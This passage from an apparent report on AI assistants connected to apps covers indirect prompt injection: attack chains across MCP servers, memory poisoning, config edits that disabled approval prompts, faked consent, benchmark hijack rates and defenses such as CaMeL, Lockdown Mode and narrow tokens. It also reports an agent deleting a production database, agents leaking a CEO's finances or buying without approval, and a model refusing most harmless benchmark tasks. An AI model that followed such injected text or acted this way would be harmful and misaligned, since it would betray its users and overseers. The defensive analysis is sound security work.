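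The lower totals hold only if the sessions share nothing. ZombieAgent carried instructions from one chat to the next through ChatGPT's memory. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers emailed instructions to a connected agent, which saved them to long-term memory more than half the time. If two sessions read the same memory, text that enters through the calendar in one can still lead to a tool call in the other.

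### What the count leaves out

Counting routes by multiplication gives every route equal weight, but a route that ends in a password vault is far more harmful than one that ends in a shopping list. A sensible user would look at the most harmful routes before the total number of routes.

The count also leaves out each route's chance of success. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested whether an attack's success depends on where in a series of tool calls the malicious text arrives. The attack on GPT-4o-mini worked in 12 of 20 trials when the first tool returned the text, in four when the second did and in two when the third did. It never worked at the fourth or fifth position, although 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 16%. An app that the assistant consults first may therefore be a more dangerous entry point than one it consults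 last. The comparison used only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants.

The number of routes also doesn't reflect the scope of each connector's access. A GitHub connector adds the same number of routes whether its token covers one repository or all of them.

Attackers can also go beyond the connectors that the user set up, either by stealing credentials, as at Cline, or by changing the assistant's configuration. Willison describes configuration flaws that Rehberger found in two coding agents. Amp could edit a settings file to enable new commands and MCP servers, and a similar edit in GitHub Copilot turned off requests for approval. An attack on Amp could therefore add connectors while it was running, so counting them beforehand would have given too low a number.

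Some attacks enter through something other than a connector, so a list of connected apps doesn't show every way in. AgentFlayer began with an uploaded file. According to The Next Web, the security company Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could hijack Claude in Chrome. Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that a person had made the click, so another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

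### The lethal trifecta

To steal data, an attacker needs a way to send it out as well as a route to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An entry connector provides the untrusted content, a target connector provides the private data, and an exit channel provides the way out. One connector can supply more than one of the three. A mailbox holds private messages, receives text from anyone who knows the address and can usually send mail, so it may provide all three by itself.

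Willison notes that vendors usually fixed the leaks he had collected by blocking the route through which data left. This works when the vendor controls the product's features. A user who combines tools from several developers may create a route that none of them anticipated, and Willison advises such users to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

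The trifecta is a yes-or-no test, so it complements the route count. Once an assistant has all three capabilities, connecting another document store doesn't change the answer, but it gives an attacker more data to steal. The test is also less useful for someone with many connectors, because the answer will almost always be yes.

Willison's test concerns data theft. Physical and destructive attacks need no exit channel, because no data has to come back to the attacker. When Atlas ordered goods on Amazon, the attacker's gain was the parcel. Brodt and colleagues apply the trifecta to data theft and treat physical and financial harm as separate outcomes, which depend on what the application is allowed to do. Removing every exit channel therefore protects a user's data but doesn't stop an attacker from controlling their heating.

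An attack may not need a tool call. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, cites an example from the security company Barracuda in which a phishing email contained hidden instructions for an assistant to include a false priority task in its summary. The task was to change a supplier's bank details. An assistant that could only read mail could still pass on the task, and an employee who trusted the summary might carry it out.

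An assistant that can delete data is also dangerous without an attacker. In Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, the founder of PocketOS, a software company, says that the coding assistant Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and that a cloud provider then deleted the backups. By his account, the company lost its data even though none of it reached an outsider.

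### Dangerous combinations across MCP servers

The largest survey suggests that a single connector seldom gives an agent all three parts of the trifecta, although The Next Web claims that connectors do so by default. The survey suggests that the danger usually comes from combining connectors, which *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, calls "connector chaining". For example, a tool that queries a database and a tool that sends email may each comply with a company's rules, but together they can send confidential records to a stranger.

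Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the ingredients are. They collected 1,360 MCP servers from two hosting sites and a public list. A language model read the descriptions of the servers' 12,230 tools and picked out 5,666 that seemed risky. The researchers then ran those tools in Cursor, and three reviewers checked the results. They confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total:

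| Capability | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 4.0% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% |
| All three | 2 | 0.02% |

The first three groups overlap slightly, but 98% of the confirmed tools had only one of the capabilities. A company that reviews tools one at a time would therefore find almost none that could steal data on its own. Likewise, only two of the 1,360 servers had all three capabilities.

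These figures are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues found a tool that takes in outside text on only three of 54 servers for email and other communication, even though anyone can usually write to a mailbox. They classed Desktop Commander, the extension in LayerX's attack, only as a reader of private data, although a command line can also fetch web pages and send files. About 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain accounts with outside services, and others didn't run reliably. The survey covers the servers developers publish, not the ones people install, so it can't show how many users have a dangerous combination.

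Taking one tool from each of the three groups gives about 38 million possible chains, though most would make little sense. Zhao and colleagues tested ten. They built nine by randomly combining popular tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. In each test, a user asked Cursor to read a page or an email that contained hidden instructions. Cursor ran tools without asking for approval.

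Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, which is the paper's headline result, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the contents through Gmail, worked eight times. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a planning board and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. The researchers conclude that attacks work better when the tools have related purposes. This is plausible, because it makes little sense to put a work plan into the name of a record folder, but ten chains that also differed in other ways are weak evidence for it.

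The choice of model also mattered. In a separate test of the chain from web page to file to email, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need to know which tools the victim has installed, but their tests don't establish this. The researchers wrote instructions that guided the model toward the private-data tool and the sending tool in each chain. An attacker who doesn't know the setup would have to guess it or make the model find out which tools it can use. Only one of the thirty-six cases that Brodt and colleagues compiled includes that kind of search. Users with a common combination of tools, such as Gmail, a calendar and a file store, may therefore be the most exposed, since an attacker can write one set of instructions and expect it to fit many of them.

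### Whether more connectors make an attack more likely to work

An extra connector gives a successful attacker more to reach. It could also make success more likely in the first place, for example because a model has more opportunities to misuse a tool. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, come closest to testing this. They connected an assistant to between one and five MCP servers and put one server under the attacker's control:

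| Servers | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that spread to other servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The attack's failure rate fell from 52.2% to 21.7%, dropping by about a fifth with each added server. Its success rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.6. If the hostile server was the only entry point and every server was a target, the number of routes rose fivefold, which would make it a poor predictor of how often an attack works.

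The figures don't separate the effect of the number of servers from the effect of what each one can do. A file server and a messaging server provide different tools, and a single very useful server could account for much of the increase. The attacker was also stronger than most in the table of cases, because someone who runs a server controls everything it returns, while the sender of an invitation controls only a few lines. The models dated from 2024.

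The same paper has better evidence that the flow of information between servers itself matters. Attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time when the researchers let information flow freely between servers, and 8.7% of the time when they blocked all such flows. But blocking them also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed from 94.2% to 61.8%, because many useful tasks also move information between servers.

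In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran a small exploratory test of hiding tools from the agent. Injections succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the agent could see every tool, and in none when it could see an average of about 2.4. Most of the difference arose because the agent could no longer call the tool that the attacker wanted. That is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that a model with fewer tools is better at recognizing an attack. The test covered one agent and six tasks, and the way the agent called its tools changed along with the number it could see.

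Rai's main setup used a second, smaller model to choose which tools to hide. This selection step can itself become a target. When an ordinary prompted language model made the choice, a malicious tool description could fully control it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of connectors. To measure it, researchers would have to keep the model, the user's request, the malicious text and the target tool the same, and add only connectors that the attack doesn't use. A flat success rate would mean that the number of connectors matters only because it affects what an attacker can reach, while a rising one would mean that even a harmless-looking connector carries some risk.

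### Connectors that change after the user approves them

The number of routes that a user's connectors give an attacker might change within weeks. PromptArmor's 2026 study, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, followed 2,517 connectors for about six weeks, from mid-May to the end of June. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in making them look alarming.

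During that time, 931 of the connectors, or 37%, changed. Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when to call a tool. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24. The number of its tools that could write rose from three to ten, and the number that could do something OpenAI classes as destructive rose from zero to four.

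The change described in the title is less dramatic than it sounds. One change every nine minutes for six weeks is about 6,700 changes, or fewer than three per connector on average. Well over half of the connectors didn't change at all, and many of the changes were routine edits.

A much smaller group matters most for an attacker's reach. Twenty-one connectors, under 1% of the total, could previously only read but gained tools that could create, edit or delete content, including some that could send email. An attacker might now be able to use these connectors to send data out or do damage, even if the user has connected nothing new. According to PromptArmor, such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. An access token with narrow permissions may still block a new tool.

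The number of actions in ChatGPT's catalog rose from 7,148 in early May to 20,214 at the end of June. Most of this growth came from new connectors, whose number rose from 1,014 to 1,933, but the average connector also grew from about seven actions to more than ten. No user has the whole catalog connected, so the average is more relevant to a user's exposure than the total. Approving one connector in June typically gave ChatGPT more tools than it would have in May.

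PromptArmor also found that 283 connectors had begun to put their own instructions into the model's context, through a field that ChatGPT had just introduced. Most of them use the field to explain how their tools work. But the field also lets a connector influence the model even if outsiders can't add content to the connected app. Home controls are only a target in the example above, but they would also become an entry point if an attacker broke into the company that makes the connector and changed its instructions. PromptArmor doesn't report an attack of this kind.

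In a separate review, *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor examined all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged 189 of them highly likely to call another AI service to answer a request. For example, a search of the user's Zoom meetings can pass the search text to Zoom's AI and from there to other companies. PromptArmor based these judgments on what each tool appeared to do and didn't observe the calls.

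This increases the number of companies that handle the user's data, which is PromptArmor's main concern. The effect on an attacker's reach is less clear. Many of the flagged tools search, summarize or transcribe, and a service that only returns text can't open a mailbox. It could still pass hidden instructions back to Claude in its answer, and the user may not learn from the connector's description that a second model took part.

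### A leak without an attacker

In October 2026, the personal finances of Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, appeared in his company's Slack, although nobody had tried to steal them. Mac used several agents made with Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceXAI. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and another, "Chief of Staff", was linked to his work Slack, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

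According to Heaton, who summarizes a Business Insider report, Mac had asked for a monthly report on his accounts that only he would see. The agent was supposed to post it in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat of his agents, but it appeared in "Exec-team", a company Slack channel. The message showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and regular payments such as car insurance. None of the reports mentions account numbers. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian news report, says other executives could see the message for about two hours.

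The reports disagree about how the information crossed over. Heaton writes that all of Mac's agents shared the same underlying connections. Heute reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* noted at launch that SpaceXAI hadn't published documentation on the bot's delegated credentials or approval policies, so a user would have had trouble finding out in advance how information could pass between agents. The main facts come from Mac, who told Mint he thought he had kept his personal and work setups separate.

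On either account, giving the agents different names and jobs didn't put them in separate sessions for the purpose of counting routes, because data from the bank could reach Slack directly or through a second agent. Read-only access to the bank prevented the agent from transferring Mac's money, but it didn't protect his privacy, because the Slack connection allowed writing.

The accident also involved only two parts of the trifecta, the agents' access to private data and their ability to send it to other people. A confusion between two similar names caused it. Removing untrusted content from an assistant would stop an attacker from steering it, but wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake.

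Mint describes another user, Annica Benning, whose shopping agent bought a bikini that she says she never approved. The agent, made by the startup Instinct, normally sent her an approval link before charging a credit card. This time it paid with store credit, which the approval step apparently didn't cover. Like Mac, she had safeguarded the connection she was thinking about, but the agent used a different one.

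Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. He disconnected Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment accounts anyway. Disconnecting Slack alone would have prevented a repeat in the same channel, but an agent that could still read his bank balance and send email might have emailed the balance to the wrong people.

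## Ways to limit how far a hijacked assistant can go

Developers, administrators and users can keep a stranger's text from hijacking the model, stop a hijacked model from using other connectors, delay the harmful action, or issue credentials that don't permit it. Defenses against hijacking mostly rely on a model's judgment, so they sometimes fail. Many of the other defenses are fixed rules, which still apply to a hijacked model but also block some legitimate work.

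### Resisting the text at the entry

Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against injections written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Anthropic also uses probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

Neither defense requires the user to disconnect anything, but a model can become too cautious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on a benchmark for injection attacks. They suspect the model associated the benchmark's setting with attacks, so it may refuse far less often in everyday use.

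The security company Gray Swan built a newer benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the public competition that preceded it. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which hidden text tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment. Its 1,130 attacks are ones that tended to work on more than one model. In July 2026, Anthropic published these results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that reports the model's safety tests:

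| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards. It ran its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference did not favor Claude.

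The table predates OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against Astra in the company's own automated test, down from 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the 3.77% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Luna was more than twice as easy to hijack as Sol, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

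VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026 and found that Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3. Gemini users therefore have less information about how well it resists these attacks.

### Why a low rate still matters when attackers can retry

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works would be

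1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* at 3.1% and 15 attempts, this gives 38%. The measured figure was 20%, because the attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one attack in a given scenario will often resist the next. Retrying still made the attacker more than six times as likely to succeed as a single attempt did.

An older model shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

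The sender of a malicious invitation usually gets no feedback but can send the same text to many people, and a thief looking for passwords may not care whose they are. If 10,000 assistants read the text and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the attacker hijacks 20 on average.

Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favor the attacker, since a real attacker doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each new attempt. That is a fair point about an attack on one executive, but it is less reassuring about mass mailings, although these also give the vendor more chances to notice the attack text.

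The company's other tests let the attacker refine its methods. Gray Swan's automated tool made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. With Anthropic's probes switched on, 0.18% of the attempts succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to four.

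In a separate browser test with ten attempts per scenario, attackers hijacked Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios and Mythos 5 in 71, even though the two models had scored almost equally on the Gray Swan benchmark. After Anthropic added auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack succeeded against either model. This is a very good result, but with only 129 scenarios tested, the true hijacking rate could still be nearly 3%.

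Filters also vary in quality, so you can't tell much about how well a product is protected just from knowing that it has one. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with an improved version.

### Separate sessions and the Rule of Two

Defenses at the pivot assume that some injections will get through. The simplest is to divide connectors between sessions that share no memory, which reduces the number of routes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test for deciding what may share a session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

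- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads new messages (A), searches the mailbox (B) and sends replies (C). The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but it would then miss inquiries from new customers. Removing B would mean running it without the user's real mail, which is useful only for testing. The developer could remove C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or by having the user check each draft before it is sent.

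The agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It could research a topic on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any hidden instructions from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could not send the files out. The switch has to be one-way, because if communication were restored later, the agent could send the files to the attacker.

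The third property makes this rule broader than Willison's lethal trifecta, since it covers deleting a file or opening a window as well as leaking data. But the rule depends on what the developer considers sensitive. An assistant that reads strangers' text and controls the heating would have only A and C if the developer decided heating wasn't sensitive.

Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no attack tests. It says the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, so an assistant that follows the rule could still pass on a false task, as in Barracuda's example.

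### Fixing the plan before the assistant reads anything

Separate sessions prevent the assistant from combining apps. CaMeL, a research system published in 2025, allows the combination but decides which tool calls to make before any untrusted text arrives. Its privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program, which is run by ordinary software called an interpreter. A second, quarantined model processes outside text but has no tools.

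Suppose the user asks what is on tomorrow's calendar, and an attacker has put an instruction to open a window in the title of one event:

1. The privileged model receives the question and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the events, has the quarantined model summarize them, and shows the summary to the user.
2. The interpreter fetches the events and stores them in a variable. The privileged model never sees what the variable contains.
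3. The quarantined model reads the events, including the attacker's title. It may follow the instruction, but all it can do is write text.
4. The interpreter shows that text to the user and stops. The program contained no call to the window controls, so the window stays shut.

The attacker may still have corrupted the summary. The next turn is also a risk, because the real attack on Gemini took effect only after the user said thanks. If the application passes the summary to the privileged model as ordinary conversation in that turn, the attacker's title could influence the new plan.

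Peters-Gill and colleagues call the property that protects the window "control-flow integrity", which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can still affect which of those sequences happens. For example, if a user asks the assistant to open the window unless there is an early meeting, anyone who can add an early meeting can keep the window shut.

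The main drawback is reduced flexibility. When the user in LayerX's demonstration asked Claude to "take care of" a calendar event, the right steps depended on what the event contained. A privileged model that can't read the event can't plan those steps. It also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so someone must document the exact format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool they tested. An assistant with hundreds of outside connectors would need the same information from each connector's developer.

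According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo in its original evaluation and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email, banking and travel.

Later tests on harder tasks found a larger drop in success rates. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 multi-step professional tasks in which a central agent delegates to four specialist agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

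### How an injection can pass between protected agents

Delegation also created a security gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL: an orchestrator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to also send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

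The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans because their privileged models never received the hidden text. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the messaging agent's privileged model received the attacker's instruction and added the email to its plan.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it can happen in any system with at least two agents where one tool returns untrusted text and agents can pass on what their tools return. In such a system, some user request will put the untrusted text among the trusted instructions to an agent. Gemini's design, with its orchestrator and separate agents, belongs to the same general class.

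The multi-CaMeL defense divides each request between agents into two parts. The first contains written instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The second carries data that the receiving agent can use but its privileged model can't read. For example, the orchestrator would put "send this summary to Julie" in the first part and the summary in the second.

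The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that they had adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and none with multi-CaMeL. The success rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to zero. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't measure any benefit for that model. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

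These agents ran without rules about where data could go, so the results cover attacks that add tool calls, but not attacks that change the data in a call the user wanted.

### Labels that follow the data

If a fixed plan includes a step that sends an email, an attacker could try to change the recipient or the content without changing the plan. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. For instance, a policy could prohibit emailing anything derived from a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read that file.

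Microsoft's researchers built FIDES, also published in 2025, around such labels. FIDES marks data by whether its source is trusted and who may see it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. A summary that draws on both a confidential contract and a stranger's email would count as confidential and untrusted, and the software could refuse to send it outside the company.

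However, someone has to write the policies, and they must be strict enough to prevent data leaks but loose enough to let the assistant forward a harmless document. The organization must also know who may read each file, which is easier in a company with well-kept permissions than in one person's mailbox.

### Limiting the sites that a browser assistant can combine

The simplest way to limit a browser assistant is to run it without the user's logins. Meta proposes this for a research assistant that reads arbitrary web pages. The assistant runs in a sandboxed browser with no saved sessions and little private information beyond the user's request. This would have stopped Comet from opening Gmail in Brave's demonstration, but an assistant without logins also couldn't check the user in for a flight.

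Perplexity lets users block Comet on chosen sites. This could protect their most valuable accounts, such as their mailbox and password manager, if they block those sites before an attack does any harm.

A browser could instead choose the permitted sites for each task. In December 2025, Google described such a design for Chrome's assistant, with separate limits on the sites it can read and the sites where it can also click and type. Web pages must not influence the choice, or an attacker could gain access to the user's bank by placing a request for it in a page's text.

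### Closing the exits with Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that closes or narrows many of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in February for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so no request reaches an attacker's server. The mode also limits or turns off images in answers, Deep Research, the agent mode, live connectors and file downloads. It should block the routes that AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak used to send data out, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention testing it against either attack.

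Lockdown Mode's protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, but users lose a lot of functionality. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*, the unavailable features include ChatGPT's finance and shopping tools. OpenAI recommends the mode for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

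Companies can keep selected apps, or selected actions within them, available in Lockdown Mode. This makes the mode more practical but can reopen a way for data to get out. If an administrator allows ChatGPT to send email, for example, an attacker may be able to use that permission. Pulse 2.0 reports that OpenAI considers broad write actions and untrusted apps high-risk, and read-only actions in trusted apps lower-risk. Even in Lockdown Mode, hidden text in an uploaded file or cached page can distort ChatGPT's answer.

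For people who leave the mode off, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features. In its coding assistant, Codex, the label appears beside the internet access setting, with an explanation of the risks. The label helps users decide whether to use a feature, but it doesn't stop an attack.

### Confirmation, undo and spending caps

Google added confirmations for sensitive actions to Gemini in 2025, and most other assistants use them for at least some actions. They work only if people read them. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, most testers failed to reject a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that many people don't. Meta likewise says its Rule of Two can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

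Better wording in permission requests might help. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Send six meeting titles to an address outside your company?" gives the user much more information than "Allow Gmail?" The guide also recommends thresholds that let routine work continue, so that people see fewer requests and notice the unusual ones.

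The request for approval should also appear somewhere the assistant can't control, as 1Password's optional pop-up does. Yair got past Gemini's confirmations by faking consent in the conversation.

Undo helps when the service can restore what an attack changed or deleted, such as a calendar event. It doesn't help once a stranger has read a private message, and it may come too late to reverse a payment. Restoring deleted data also requires a backup that survives the deletion, and PocketOS's backups did not.

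Spending caps and lists of permitted payees limit the loss from a bad purchase, but they would miss a case OpenAI describes, in which an agent that processes invoices renews a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a new contract. The company needs a rule about the kind of commitment as well as its price.

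### Narrow tokens and administrator controls

Restricted credentials can limit an attack even when the model, the filters and the user all fail to detect it. OpenAI's guide recommends issuing a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person who started the task. The agent exchanges that token for short-lived credentials that permit a specific action on a specific service.

An agent asked about tomorrow's calendar might receive permission only to read events. If a malicious event title then made the agent try to open a window, the smart-home service would reject the request. But the system has to work out the right permissions from the user's words. This is easy for a question about tomorrow's meetings but much harder for "take care of it", which could justify almost any permission.

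Short-lived tokens also reduce the damage from theft, because a copied token soon stops working. They don't remove the need to revoke access during an incident. According to the guide, stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid, as happened at Cline, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already in progress.

Individual users rarely get such detailed control, but administrators can restrict what each connector does. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* compares the settings in several products:

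- **Claude:** administrators can allow a tool, require approval for it or block it.
- **ChatGPT:** they can allow all of an app's actions, only those that read data, or a custom selection.
- **Microsoft 365 Copilot:** they can switch each connector on or off and offer it to selected users first.

ChatGPT's custom setting also lets the administrator allow all actions that a developer adds later, only those that read data, or none. This addresses the risk that a connector gains the ability to write after the user has approved it. Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business but off in the Enterprise and Edu plans.

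Accepting new read actions automatically still carries some risk because, as PromptArmor notes, even a search query can send private data out. Keeping new actions off until someone reviews them is safer, and OpenAI's guide recommends it for meaningful changes. However, a company with many connectors would need to make time for the reviews.

The reviewers also have to consider connectors together. OpenAI's guide recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually, especially when one can read sensitive data and another can send it out. In PromptArmor's example, hidden instructions in a customer's Zendesk support ticket make the assistant post a confidential Confluence article as its reply.

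### Whether better models will make broad connection safe

Some people think model training and filters have nearly solved the problem. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the browser test in which no attacks succeeded. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said that with layered defenses the success rate "drops to ~0."

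The recent improvement supports them. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5. If rates keep falling, strict rules may start to do users more harm than good. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that excessive restrictions can also push employees toward tools their company doesn't control.

Others doubt that a model can ever provide enough protection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on a security weblog, welcomes Meta's "hard boundaries" and criticizes some people at Anthropic and OpenAI for still saying the flaw can be fixed. A test can include only the attacks that its designers thought of or their tools discovered, and criminals can keep looking for new ones after a model's release. OpenAI's guide takes a similar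 view for the most serious actions, saying that advisory checks, such as a second model's review, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

Structural limits can fail too. CaMeL's guarantee did not hold between agents, and Zenity twice bypassed Perplexity's block on local files. But developers can often find the missing rule and add it, as the multi-CaMeL researchers did. When a model follows a malicious email, developers have a much harder time working out which other emails would also work.

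At present rates, an attack may succeed only once in several hundred attempts. That may be acceptable if the worst result is an unwanted calendar event, but not for a password vault or a company's release credentials, where one success can expose many other systems. For those targets, a fixed limit on the assistant is worth some lost convenience, even with the most resistant model.

Better models could also lose less performance under such limits, because a model that plans well needs less freedom to change its plan after reading a stranger's text. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by about 25 percentage points on average, but by about 14 points with the two strongest models.
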